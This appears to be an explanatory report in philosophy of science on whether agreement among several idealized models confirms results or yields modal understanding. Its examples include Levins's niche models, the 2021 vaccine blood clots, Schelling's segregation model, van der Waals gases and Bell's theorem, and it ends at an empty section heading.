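# Modal understanding from families of models: what agreement among different models shows about how a phenomenon could arise

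## Why would anyone learn from several false models at once?

Modal understanding, in the philosophy of science, is understanding of the ways a phenomenon could come about. Some philosophers use the idea to make sense of a common scientific practice. Ecologists, economists and climate scientists often study one phenomenon with several models, all false in some respects, and give special weight to the results on which the models agree. The usual defence is that agreement makes a result more likely to be true. Many philosophers doubt this, and a few hold that agreement gives modal understanding instead. The dispute goes back to a proposal by the biologist Richard Levins in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966).

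### Models, idealizations and phenomena

A model is a simplified representation of some part of the world, and philosophers call that part the model's target system. A model may be a wooden car in a wind tunnel, a set of equations, a computer simulation or a trained network. The standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the billiard-ball model of a gas and the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for the numbers of predators and their prey.

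Nearly all models contain idealizations, which are assumptions that the modellers know to be false of the target. Physicists assume frictionless planes and bodies with all their mass at one point, and economists assume agents who know everything. An idealization differs from an omission. A model of the solar system that gives only the planets' positions leaves out their colour without implying anything false, whereas a model in which the planets are perfect spheres contains a falsehood, though a harmless one for most purposes.

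One way to check that a false assumption is harmless is to remove it. A physicist who has treated an ice rink as frictionless can add a little friction to the equations and see how much the motion changes. Some idealizations can't be removed this way because the model stops working without them, and philosophers still disagree about how far a scientist must be able to remove an idealization before relying on it. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the usual philosophical standard is too strict and that looser procedures can also justify using a false assumption.

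Weisberg (2005) points out in *Robustness Analysis* that physicists can often use a well-confirmed background theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, to estimate how much distortion each idealization introduces. Population biologists have no such theory. They build several models of the same phenomenon, all idealized, and need another way to tell which results to trust.

A phenomenon here is a stable, repeatable feature of the world, as distinct from the data that record it. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, explained the distinction with the melting point of lead. An experimenter takes many thermometer readings, which differ slightly even with good equipment and a single sample. These readings are the data, and the phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327 °C. The experimenter estimates this temperature from the mean of the readings, and no single reading need match it.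 A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near that temperature, but not why one particular reading was a fraction of a degree high, because that also depends on the purity of the sample, the state of the thermometer and when someone read it.

In ecology, too, a model of predation has to account for how predator and prey numbers rise and fall together, and a single field count is only evidence about that pattern. So a model can be slightly wrong about every individual record and still get the phenomenon right. When modellers report that their models agree, they usually mean that the models agree about a phenomenon, often a purely qualitative one, such as one quantity rising when another does.

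### Levins's problem

In the 1960s, population biology was joining fields that had developed separately. Population geneticists tracked gene frequencies and usually assumed a constant environment. Population ecologists let the environment vary but treated all members of a species as genetically alike. Evidence was growing that ecological and evolutionary change happen on similar timescales, so biologists could no longer safely leave either out.

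One remedy would have been a single model that included everything. Levins called this the brute force approach and thought it might take 100 simultaneous partial differential equations. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime. The equations would have no exact solution and would be too much for the computers of the day. Even if someone solved them, the answer would consist of ratios of sums of products of parameters, which would mean nothing to the reader. Computers are now vastly faster, but their speed doesn't make such an answer easier to understand.

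Biologists therefore had to simplify, and Levins held that every way of simplifying sacrifices something, because no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as one would like. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that matter to one organism over a short period and made exact predictions for that situation alone. Physicists who moved into biology mostly gave up realism, hoping that slightly false assumptions would lead to only small errors in their conclusions. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models were often just graphs showing whether a curve rises or falls, or bends inwards or outwards, without specifying its exact equation.

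Even models as loose as these contain artificial assumptions. A biologist who derives a result from one model cannot tell, from that model alone, whether the result comes from the part that is true of nature or from the simplifications. Levins contrasted this with reading a map. Everyone knows that places next to each other on a map are next to each other on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. Biologists have no such shared knowledge about mathematical models of populations, so they can end up studying the equivalent of the paper fibres without noticing.

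Levins's solution was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but differ in their simplifications. If the models lead to similar results, the biologist has what Levins called a robust theorem. He summed up the idea in the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." A robust theorem is a conditional claim that if the models' common structure is present, their shared result follows.

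The models are false in their idealizations, and some of each model's consequences follow only because of these. If the models contain different falsehoods, their spurious consequences should differ too, and any consequences common to all of them should come from the assumption they share. This reasoning depends mainly on the falsehoods being independent, because two models that share a falsehood may well agree because of it.

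### A theorem that held up and one that did not

Levins's main example is a theorem about the niche of a species, roughly the range of conditions in which it does well. According to the theorem, species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches and tend towards polymorphism, the coexistence of several distinct types in one population. Where the environment is diverse but certain, species specialize.

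His first model has two conditions, say wet and dry. Each type of organism has fitness W₁ in the wet and W₂ in the dry, and p is the share of wet conditions. If wet and dry patches lie so close together that every individual experiences both, the population grows at the rate pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂. If whole generations are either wet or dry, growth multiplies from one generation to the next and the rate is W₁ᵖW₂¹⁻ᵖ. The theorem depends on the fact that one low value pulls a product down much further than it pulls down an average.

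Suppose that a wet-loving type doubles in each wet generation and falls to a fifth in each dry one, while a dry-loving type does the reverse. A population kept at half of each type multiplies by 1.1 per generation whatever the weather. If six of every ten patches are wet, a purely wet-loving population grows by a factor of 1.28 per generation and does better than the mixture. If instead six of every ten generations are wet, the purely wet-loving population shrinks to about a tenth of its size over ten generations, while the mixture grows to 2.6 times its size. Levins adds that the two environments must differ by more than a single type can tolerate, since otherwise one intermediate type does best in both.

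The second model allows a continuous range of environments instead of just two. It fixes only the total fitness C of each species, which can be spread over the conditions in any way. The best allocation puts all of C on the most common condition when conditions vary in space, but when they vary in time it is W(s) = C·P(s), where W(s) is fitness in condition s and P(s) is the frequency of that condition, so a wider spread of conditions gives a wider niche.

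Both of these models make the same simplification: they identify the population that would do best but ignore the genetics that determines whether evolution can produce it. Levins therefore added a third model, with a single gene in two variants, in which the rules of inheritance limit the mixtures that can occur. Sufficient variation in the environment broadens the niche in this model too. Polymorphism can also appear in it for an unrelated reason, because individuals with one copy of each variant are fitter on average, and Levins carefully separated that effect from the theorem.

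He set beside this a result that he considered fragile: that species with a high intrinsic rate of increase, r, have smaller populations on average. According to Levins it follows from the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population and K is the number that the environment can support. The biologist Egbert Leigh had also derived it in 1965 from a system of many predators and prey with no K in it. Two rather different models agreed, then. Levins nevertheless rejected the result as a biological fact, because he traced it in both cases to the same accident. A high r in these models speeds up the growth of a small population, as intended, but it also speeds up the crash of a population that has grown too large, and nobody had meant r to stand for that. If one adds a term −mx to the logistic equation for losses to outside predators, the result can reverse. A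 population with a fixed K then settles at K(1 − m/r), which gets larger as r does.

The case shows why counting models can mislead. Levins found the fault by working out why each model gave the result, whereas a list of the models that gave it would have suggested there was no fault.

### Is it true, or how could it come about?

Levins wrote of "truth", and on the most natural reading he meant that agreement among models supports the result on which they agree. Philosophers call such support confirmation. In the sense that matters here, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if it raises the probability of H:

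P(H given E) > P(H).

Confirmation in this sense can be slight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject gives the example of a test for a rare disease. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has the disease, and that the test is positive for that person and for 50 of the healthy ones. A positive result confirms the diagnosis because it raises the probability of disease from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent, but the diagnosis is still very probably wrong.

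With models, H is the shared result and E is the fact that the models share it. A scientist would want E to confirm H because, as Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) note in *Robustness analysis*, models in economics, evolutionary biology and climate science are often difficult or impossible to check in another way, such as by successful prediction. They add that philosophers have suspected Levins's method of being too good to be true, since it seems to produce knowledge of the world from a collection of unrealistic models.

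A scientist might also want to learn from several models the different ways the result could come about. For example, an office manager locks a room in the evening and finds it still locked in the morning, with nothing broken but a laptop missing. A colleague suggests that someone borrowed the spare key from the front desk, climbed over the wall through the space above the ceiling tiles, or hid in the cupboard at closing time and later left through the door, which locks itself when it shuts. The manager checks the key, the tiles and the latch, and finds that each of the three methods would have worked.

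The accounts differ in almost everything except the ending, in which a thief has the laptop and the room is locked. That shared ending is no evidence that there was a thief, because the colleague made up each account to end that way. The owner may have taken the laptop home. A manager who had thought the room impossible to enter should now find a theft easier to believe, but that is because the routes work. To find out what happened, the manager needs something like a recording from the corridor.

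Still, the manager knows more than before. A new lock would stop a person with the spare key but not someone coming through the ceiling. All three routes begin with getting into the building, so a guard at the entrance would make each one harder. These conclusions hold whichever account is correct, and even if none is.

Scientists also ask about possibilities of this sort. Levins recalled that J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, who founded mathematical population genetics, assumed a constant environment although they knew that environments change. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change, and the assumption did no harm for that purpose. Philosophers call an answer to such a question a how-possibly explanation, a claim of the form "it is possible that p because q".

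The niche models can serve the same purpose. Levins found that variation over time, patchiness, habitat productivity and the way a species hunts can all have similar effects on its niche, because they all contribute to the uncertainty of its environment. He conceded that this loses information, since a biologist cannot identify the source of the uncertainty from its effects alone. But the biologist still learns several ways a broad niche could have arisen.

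Levins later described his own aim in terms closer to this. In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized him for offering agreement among models as a substitute for observation. In a reply that Weisberg quotes, Levins said he had never meant to do without observation, which guides the choice of the common assumption and later tests the predictions. He described the search for robust theorems as a way to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing" and still understand the system. O'Reilly (2021) goes much further in the master's thesis *Modal Understanding of Robustness Analysis*, denying that agreement confirms predictions at all and locating its value in modal understanding, a notion taken from the philosophers Soazig Le Bihan and Armond Duwell.

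Agreement might confirm a result in some cases, show how it could arise in others, and occasionally do both, so there is no need to choose between the two in advance. This report asks what agreement among different and partly false models reveals, and under what conditions. An answer must first distinguish knowing how something could happen from knowing that it does, and explain modal understanding. The report then covers how modellers test for agreement, the arguments over whether it confirms anything, and what it shows about how a phenomenon could arise. Climate models then provide a case in which governments rely on the answer. Machine-learning models come last, because their users often cannot tell why they yield the results they do, and it is unclear whether one such model, or many that agree, can show how anything in the world could happen.

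## How does knowing how something could happen differ from knowing that it does?

In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), the philosopher William Dray described a radio broadcast of a baseball game. The announcer said a long fly ball was going to hit high on the fence, and then that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew the fence was twenty feet high could not work out how he had reached the ball. The spectators could have told them that the scorekeeper sat on a high platform at the back of the field, and that the fielder had run up its ladder.

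The listeners already knew that the catch had happened, but they couldn't reconcile it with their other beliefs until they learned about the ladder. The ladder doesn't show that the catch was inevitable, or even likely. Dray held that "how could that have happened?" is a different question from "why did it happen?", and that an answer to the first is complete once it removes the reason for thinking the event impossible.

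Carl Hempel, the leading theorist of explanation at the time, disagreed. He held that an explanation is an argument from laws and initial conditions which shows that the event was to be expected. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) he replied that people ask how-possibly questions because some of their beliefs are mistaken or incomplete. Correcting these beliefs may satisfy them, but it does not yet explain the event. Hempel also used the term "potential explanation" for an argument that has the logical form of an explanation but whose premises may be false. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Verreault-Julien, in *Understanding With Models*, uses the label "Dray-type" for accounts that treat how-possibly explanations as a distinct kind of explanation.

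The argument later moved to evolutionary biology. In *Adaptation and Environment* (1990), Robert Brandon listed five parts of a complete explanation of an adaptation: evidence that selection occurred, an ecological account of why some variants did better than others, evidence that offspring inherit the trait, information about how the population was structured, and information about what the trait evolved from. Biologists seldom have all five, so they fill the gaps with conjecture. Brandon called the result a how-possibly explanation. As evidence replaces conjecture, the explanation moves along a continuum until it counts as a how-actually explanation.

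Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, illustrates this gap with an example from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Sparrows of a certain species vary from pale to dark. A model from game theory treats the colour as a badge of status: dark birds displace pale ones from food, and the birds avoid unnecessary fights. The model shows that this arrangement is stable. On Brandon's scheme, it supplies part of the ecological account, but other research must explain the trait's inheritance and history. Bokulich warns that very different processes can produce the same pattern, so a model that reproduces a pattern may still give the wrong reason for it.

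In *Confirmation and Explaining How Possible* (2010), Patrick Forber separated kinds of explanation that Brandon had placed on one scale. A global how-possibly explanation concerns what an evolutionary process can do in an idealized population, such as whether status badges can ever be stable. A local one draws on what biologists know about a particular population to explain how the process could have produced a trait there, such as status badges in these sparrows. Forber argued that this work also matters for confirmation, because biologists can use it to identify which hypotheses are genuine rivals and therefore worth testing against each other.

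### An unfinished explanation or a different claim?

Followers of Brandon think of a how-possibly explanation as a how-actually explanation that lacks either detail or evidence. Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues note in *Modeling the Possible* that philosophers who explain phenomena by their causal mechanisms mostly share this view and treat how-possibly models as intermediate stages. Continental drift fits this view well. Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had moved, which accounted for their matching coastlines and similar fossils in distant places, but he couldn't say what force had moved them. Geologists have since replaced his model with plate tectonics, which kept the idea of moving continents.

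The view fits less well when nobody expects the possibility to occur in nature. Synthetic biologists design XNA, a family of molecules that could store genetic information as DNA does but are chemically different. To interest biologists, an XNA molecule has to be stable, keep its code in a linear order, work inside a cell and mutate at a rate that would allow evolution. If a molecule meets these conditions, that suggests life need not have used DNA. More evidence about natural organisms won't turn this how-possibly claim into an explanation of how they actually inherit their traits, because they use DNA and RNA, but the claim can still be complete and well supported.

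The office manager who checked the ceiling tiles likewise had good evidence that a thief could have come that way but none that a thief had. The two kinds of explanation differ in which claim the evidence supports, not in how much evidence there is. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, argues that how-possibly explanations establish claims about possible explanations, how-actually explanations establish claims about actual ones, and models provide evidence for both. The same equations can therefore support a how-possibly claim today and a how-actually claim later, if someone gathers the right evidence about the target.

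In Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, the two claims have these forms:

- how-actually: p because q
- how-possibly: possibly (p because q)

Here p describes what needs explaining and q describes what explains it. "P because q" is true only if p and q are both true and q is the reason for p. A how-possibly explanation, "possibly (p because q)", can be true even when p and q are both false. But it can also be false, so scientists have something to test. For example, "a thief could have come over the wall" is false if the wall continues above the ceiling tiles to the concrete. A potential explanation in Hempel's sense, by contrast, only needs the right form and doesn't have to match anything in the world.

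The brackets matter too. Without them the sentence could mean that q explains why p is possible, as the ladder explains why a catch at twenty feet was possible. With them, "possibly" covers the whole explanation and leaves open which part of it is merely possible:

- The effect may be merely possible. A seismologist may start from a real fault and work out what an earthquake there could do to a city.
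- The cause may be merely possible. A chemist may start from the fact that life exists and try to derive it from conditions that the early Earth might have had.
- The link may be merely possible, even if the cause and the effect are both real. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a very simple model may represent both accurately and still only possibly explain. An engineer may be right that a bridge had rusted and that rust weakens bridges, although it fell because a ship hit it.

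### What knowledge leaves open and what the world allows

Whether "possibly (p because q)" is true depends on the sense of "possibly". Something is epistemically possible if a given body of knowledge doesn't rule it out. It is objectively possible if the laws, causes or mathematics allow it, regardless of what anyone knows.

Either kind of possibility can occur without the other. Before anyone has calculated some very distant digit of pi, it is epistemically possible that the digit is 7 and also that it is 8, but at most one of these is mathematically possible. Conversely, if a recording from the office corridor shows that the thief used the door, it is no longer epistemically possible that the thief used the ceiling route, although a thief could have taken it.

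To show that an explanation is epistemically possible, a scientist has to check it against the relevant knowledge and find no conflict, so one new conflicting fact can end that possibility. To show that it is objectively possible, the scientist needs a positive reason to think that the causes could work together in that way. The best evidence is producing the phenomenon. Simulations indicated that water at extremely high temperature and pressure could form superionic ice, in which the water molecules break apart, and experiments later confirmed this. They established that such ice is possible and that water can freeze without a low temperature.

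Idealization is a particular problem for claims about epistemic possibility. If q contains an assumption that scientists know to be false, their knowledge rules out "p because q". Haldane, Fisher and Wright knew that environments change, so an explanation of actual evolution that relied on a constant environment was not epistemically possible for them. It could still be objectively possible, since an environment might stay constant for long enough. An infinitely large population, another common assumption in biology, is physically impossible, so a modeller who assumes one has to show that the explanation doesn't depend on it. According to Knuuttila and colleagues, Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff argue that idealization may be less of a problem for models of objective possibilities than for models of actual systems.

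### The blood clots of 2021

In the winter and spring of 2021, some people developed unusual blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. They also had few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, which was puzzling because a shortage of platelets normally leads to bleeding. Researchers knew that these people had been vaccinated and had developed clots, but not whether the vaccine had caused the clots. Verreault-Julien recounts that they at first thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. "The clots occurred because of the vaccine" was therefore an epistemically possible explanation.

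The evidence for a link soon grew. On 7 April, *Likely link seen between AstraZeneca COVID vaccine and rare blood clots* (Kahn, 2021) reported the view of the European and British regulators. But researchers did not know what in the vaccine was to blame. Sabine Eichinger, a haematologist in Vienna, said it could be the vector (the modified virus that carries the vaccine's genetic material into cells), an additive, or something in the production process, but she didn't know which.

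Doctors already knew of a similar reaction to the blood thinner heparin. In a few patients, heparin binds to a platelet protein, and the immune system makes antibodies against the combination. The antibodies set off clotting, which uses up platelets, so the patient has clots and a low platelet count at once. According to the vaccine alliance Gavi's *What is the blood clotting disorder the AstraZeneca vaccine has been linked to?*, some scientists proposed that the vaccine might do something similar, and the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency found this plausible though unproven. The heparin reaction showed what Eichinger's list had not, that antibodies could produce this odd pair of symptoms. Doctors still did not know whether the vaccine could set off such antibodies.

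Two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* supported the idea. They found that vaccinated patients with clots had raised levels of antibodies against a complex involving platelets, TIME (2021) reported on 9 April. The papers described only 16 patients in total, and PBS's *Why would a COVID vaccine cause rare blood clots?* called the account a partial explanation. The account didn't identify what in the vaccine had provoked the antibodies. The PBS article also reported six cases among the 6.8 million people in the United States who had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. That vaccine also used an adenovirus, a type of common cold virus, as its vector, which made a fault peculiar to AstraZeneca's production a less plausible cause.

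Further data then supported the view that the vaccine caused the clots. Alexander Baker and colleagues combined modelling with laboratory experiments and found that the adenovirus in AstraZeneca's vaccine can bind to the same platelet protein as heparin does. Popular Science's *New information may explain why the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine caused blood clots* reported that scientists now knew why the vaccine may cause clots. Verreault-Julien more cautiously calls the adenovirus "the likely suspect". The caution seems right, because the virus's ability to bind the protein doesn't explain why the complication was so rare. A survey cited by McGill University found 137 reported deaths worldwide from clots after COVID vaccination.

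By the end of 2021, "the clots occurred because of the vaccine" was close to an established how-actually explanation, and "because of the vector" was a well-supported candidate for one. Evidence for the vector had made "because of an additive" less probable without excluding it. Only what researchers knew had changed, not the additives themselves. Ruling out an explanation is therefore a matter of degree in practice, and the definition of epistemic possibility doesn't specify how improbable an explanation must become before it stops counting as possible.

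### Does ignorance create possibilities?

Something is epistemically possible for a researcher if it is compatible with what the researcher knows. If the researcher learns more without giving up any earlier knowledge, whatever is compatible with the larger body of knowledge was also compatible with the smaller one. Learning can therefore remove epistemic possibilities but not add them, and the less people know, the more epistemic possibilities they have. If how-possibly explanations describe epistemic possibilities, and every true one has some value for knowledge, the awkward consequence is that ignorance becomes a source of value.

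Verreault-Julien compares Eichinger with a layperson asked about the same clots. Eichinger's medical knowledge ruled out many explanations that the layperson would have had to leave open. The layperson's list would therefore be longer, but it seems absurd to prefer it.

Counting only what the relevant experts know solves the problem of the layperson, but a new field whose experts know very little would still rank above a mature one.

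Verreault-Julien offers three other solutions for models, such as deep neural networks, whose users don't understand why they produce their results. In some cases, users know enough about the procedure to identify which factors make a difference, which limits what they can accept as possible. They can also read "possibly" in an objective sense if they know enough about what the procedure can do. Or they can say that a candidate is worth pursuing, even though nobody has justified it yet.

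The appeal to pursuit explains what was good about Eichinger's answer. Researchers could use each of her candidates to decide where to look, and a longer list of vaguer suspicions would not have helped them. But this appeal makes the how-possibly explanation valuable mainly for what later research does with it. The objective reading deals with the problem more directly, because our ignorance of a thing does not affect what it can do. It is also the hardest repair to carry out, since someone has to show that the explanation is objectively possible.

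### What can a single model justify?

Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is a standard test case. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even if a counter stays put when only about a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, the board ends up divided into large blocks of one kind. Philosophers and economists have argued ever since about whether this shows that a real city could become segregated without anyone wanting to live apart.

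The model shows at least what is possible on the board. Any model defines possibilities in this limited sense, since whatever is consistent with its core assumptions is possible and whatever contradicts them is impossible. Working out what is consistent with them can be hard, and few people would have guessed Schelling's result from the rules. Finding that result requires no facts about cities, and it doesn't yet show anything about them.

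Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff reviewed attempts to explain how a model can support conclusions about the world. They found that philosophers of science had arrived at much the same strategies as philosophers who study knowledge of possibility in general, and faced some of the same difficulties.

One old strategy treats people's ability to imagine something coherently as evidence that it is possible. This requires no facts about the world, but it would also count impossible things, such as perpetual-motion machines, as possible. In Michela Massimi's stricter version, which Knuuttila and colleagues summarize, scientists can learn about objective possibilities by imagining them within the limits of physical laws. This excludes perpetual motion, but it relies on laws already established by studying the actual world. It also offers little help with Schelling's board, because no comparably well-tested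 laws govern where people choose to live.

Sjölin Wirling, in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, starts instead from an everyday way of learning what is possible. People know that an undamaged cup could break because they have seen similar cups break. This inference is sound, but scientists often ask about possibilities for which they have no similar case to observe. Sjölin Wirling proposes that modellers then build a counterpart that resembles the target in the relevant respects, observe what actually happens in it, and infer that the same could happen to the target.

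The heparin patients were a natural counterpart of this kind. They had the same combination of clots and low platelets, and doctors already knew how it came about. Schelling's board is an artificial counterpart. It resembles a city in that its occupants respond to their neighbours and can move, but it has no rents, jobs or landlords. If people in a particular city can hardly ever afford to move, the board doesn't resemble that city in the respect that matters. Whether they can is an empirical question, so the similarity account also depends on facts about the actual world.

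Pättiniemi, Koskinen and Hirvonen, in *Epistemology of Modality*, object that many accounts of how people know what is possible require knowledge that people don't currently have. For an account based on similarity, the objection would be that nobody can tell which similarities are relevant without already knowing what causes the phenomenon. I think this overstates how much knowledge is needed in cases like the blood clots. Doctors understood the heparin reaction before the vaccine existed, so they could use it to judge what might be causing the clots without knowing what actually was. But for many social phenomena, there is no such well-understood case to compare them with, and the objection is serious.

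Grüne-Yanoff proposed a more modest use for such models in 2009. Some people may believe that a city can't become so segregated unless its residents strongly prefer their own kind. Schelling's model gives them a reason to be less confident of this, even if it resembles no particular city. They are in the situation Dray described, of thinking something impossible and then learning of a way it could happen. How far their confidence should fall depends on why they held the belief. The model is a counterexample if they had simply assumed that a strong pattern needs a strong preference behind it, but their confidence should fall much less if they had studied how people move house in real cities.

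The distinction particularly interests economists because, as Çevik (2025) observes, the dominant view among philosophers who think economic models explain is that they mostly explain how something could happen. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien have asked whether this means that anything goes. An ingenious modeller can derive almost any outcome from some set of assumptions. If a model only has to show how something could happen, it is hard to see how it could ever fail.

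They reply by separating how-possibly explanations into epistemic and objective ones, which have different kinds of value and so need separate assessment. A model offered as an epistemically possible explanation fails if it conflicts with what economists already know. A model offered as an objectively possible explanation may contradict what happens in any existing economy, but its defender must show that real causes could combine in the way it describes. Under this distinction, a modeller can't answer criticism of one claim by switching to the other. The objective claim is no easier to support, though, and a single highly idealized model will often not be enough to support it.

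Explaining how something could happen requires some facts about the actual world, but fewer than explaining how it actually happened. To argue that mild preferences could segregate a city, a modeller must know that residents notice who their neighbours are, care about it to some extent, and are able to move. To argue that these preferences did segregate Chicago, the modeller must also know what Chicago's residents wanted and how much of the pattern came from landlords, lenders and the law.

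## What is modal understanding?

The office manager who checked the three routes to the missing laptop could explain how each one worked and which precautions would block it. Soazig Le Bihan, in *Enlightening falsehoods* (2017), counts such abilities as understanding, whether or not there was a thief. She calls it modal understanding, because philosophers use "modal" for anything to do with possibility and necessity. A person has some modal understanding of a phenomenon if and only if that person "knows how to navigate some of the possibility space" that belongs to it.

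Le Bihan wanted to explain why theories and models that misrepresent the world are useful. Some of them predict badly, and on most accounts they can't explain phenomena either, because an explanation has to be true. Philosophers therefore tend to credit them with heuristic value, meaning that they help scientists find better theories and models. Le Bihan's view was that false models help in this way by giving scientists knowledge of how a phenomenon could arise.

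### Building the possibility space

Her basic unit is the dependency structure, a set of factors and the relations among them that together give rise to a phenomenon. The relations are often causal, as when a gravitational field pulls on a body. They can also be purely logical, or they can hold between a whole and its parts, as between total cholesterol and the high- and low-density kinds that make it up.

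A possible world is a complete way things might have been. In some possible worlds, gases behave at least partly as they do in ours. The possibility space for the behaviour of gases consists of every dependency structure that produces the behaviour in any of these worlds, together with the relations between the structures. One structure may be part of a larger one, two may share some factors but connect them differently, and two may be incompatible.

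These worlds need not obey the actual laws of nature. Le Bihan includes worlds whose gases are made of points with no size, which is impossible for a real gas. Her sense of "possible" is therefore wider than the one a biologist needs when asking whether XNA could work inside a cell. It also makes it easy to gain a little modal understanding, so her account depends heavily on how she measures degrees of it.

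She distinguishes three levels of skill. At the basic level, a person knows how one structure gives rise to the phenomenon; at the next, how different structures are related; and at the highest, what constrains all of them. A person shows the skill by answering questions about what would happen if things were different, by defending those answers when challenged, or by recognizing the same type of structure elsewhere, as when a physicist sees that the electric force follows an inverse-square law, like gravity. Understanding increases with the number of structures a person can handle and with how much of the phenomenon each one gives rise to.

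### A litre of carbon dioxide

In the simplest model of a gas, the ideal gas, the molecules are points that exert no forces on each other except when they collide. The pressure P then follows from

PV = nRT,

where V is the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature and R a constant. Someone with the basic level of skill can do more than put numbers into this formula. They know that the pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls, and can work out that halving the volume doubles the pressure because each molecule then hits the walls twice as often.

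The van der Waals model gives the molecules a size and lets them attract each other:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V².

The constant a measures the attraction between the molecules, and b the volume they take up. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.59 and b about 0.0427, in units of litres, atmospheres and moles.

For one mole of carbon dioxide in one litre at 300 K (about 27 °C), the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. In the van der Waals model, the molecules leave 0.957 litres free, which raises the pressure to 25.7 atmospheres. Their attraction to one another then lowers it by 3.6, to 22.1 atmospheres.

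A person reaches the second level by comparing the two models. The van der Waals equation becomes the ideal gas law when a and b are zero, so the two models differ only in the factors those terms represent. Attraction between molecules lowers the pressure and their size raises it, and at 300 K attraction has the larger effect. At 1,200 K in the same litre, the ideal gas law gives 98.5 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 99.3. The van der Waals figure is now higher because the molecules move so fast that their size matters more than their attraction. If the mole of gas occupies 25 litres at 300 K, the two results differ by less than half a per cent, since the molecules are mostly too far apart for either factor to matter.

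In both models, the pressure of a gas at fixed volume rises with temperature and the motion of the molecules contributes to the energy of the gas, so these results don't depend on how the models differ. Other results, such as condensation, require attraction between molecules. With these constants, van der Waals carbon dioxide can condense below about 304 K, whereas an ideal gas never condenses because nothing holds its molecules together. Someone who understands this knows to add attraction to a model whose gas fails to condense.

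For the third level, Le Bihan uses the laws of thermodynamics. According to the third law, the entropy of a system, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements it could be in, approaches zero as the temperature approaches absolute zero. The energy of an ideal gas of single atoms is (3/2)nRT, so each degree of cooling removes the same amount of energy. Its entropy therefore contains the term (3/2)nR ln T, which falls without limit as T approaches zero. So no real gas can obey the ideal gas law all the way to absolute zero. Although Le Bihan doesn't say so, the van der Waals model fails in the same way because its entropy contains the same term. Physicists need quantum mechanics to describe very cold gases correctly.

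The third law constrains any structure meant to yield the behaviour of cold gases as well as that of warm, dilute ones. An ideal gas yields only the warm, dilute part of the phenomenon, so the law does not exclude the worlds of ideal gases, which Le Bihan has just included in the possibility space. Whether such a constraint applies to a structure therefore depends on how much of the phenomenon the structure has to produce.

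### Two quantum theories and a theorem

In the gas example, one model improves on the other, but in quantum mechanics two incompatible theories do equally well. Physicists describe a quantum system by its wave function, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation and gives the probabilities of experimental results. They disagree about what happens when an experiment produces a single result.

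In the theory that began with Hugh Everett, the wave function is fundamental, and every possible result of an experiment occurs, each in its own branch of reality. An observer in one branch sees only the result there. In David Bohm's theory, particles are fundamental and always have definite positions. The wave function works more like a law that determines, through an additional guiding equation, how the particles move, and each experiment has just one result. Both theories yield all the known quantum phenomena where relativity doesn't matter.

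At most one of Bohm's and Everett's theories of quantum mechanics is correct. But according to Le Bihan, a physicist who knows how either theory yields quantum phenomena has some modal understanding of those phenomena, and one who can work with both theories has more. The physicist who can work with both knows that they share the wave function and its equation, and that they diverge because Bohm adds particles while Everett makes the observer part of the system.

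The third level comes from a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964. Le Bihan states it as the result that no theory which is both local and determinate can recover all quantum phenomena. A more exact statement needs three assumptions about experiments on pairs of particles that have moved far apart:

- Each measurement has a single result.
- Once the complete state of the pair is given, the result on one side does not depend on what anyone measures or finds on the other. This is locality.
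- The experimenters' choices of what to measure are not correlated with that state.

Suppose that each experimenter can make one of two measurements, and that every result is either +1 or −1. Call the results A or A′ on one side and B or B′ on the other. If the state of the pair fixes all four in advance, one can form the combination

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is zero and the other is +2 or −2. The combination is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. The limit still holds if the state fixes only the chances of each result, because this averages over cases that each obey it. The third assumption is necessary because an experimenter can make only one of the two measurements on a given particle, and so must estimate the four averages from different pairs. In quantum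 mechanics the average can reach 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have found values above 2.

At least one assumption must therefore be false. Bohm's theory is non-local, since the motion of one particle can depend on the position of the other however far apart they are. In Everett's theory, measurements don't have single results. A theory could be local and have single results if it dropped the third assumption and allowed the experimenters' choices to be correlated with the particles they measure. Few physicists want such a theory, because such a correlation would undermine experiments in general, but the theorem alone does not exclude it. Le Bihan overlooks this possibility in concluding that any theory with single results must be non-local.

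Le Bihan values Bell's theorem because it marks a boundary of the possibility space, although it isn't a theory of the phenomena and doesn't explain how the correlations arise. The boundary holds even for theories that nobody has thought of yet. The office manager's conclusion about the guard was weaker because it covered only the three routes the colleague had suggested, and a thief might have hooked the laptop out through a window from the street. Le Bihan notes that a feature shared by all the known structures may be necessary, or may come from an arbitrary assumption that everyone happened to make. This distinction matters when deciding what we can learn from agreement among models.

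### Duwell's version

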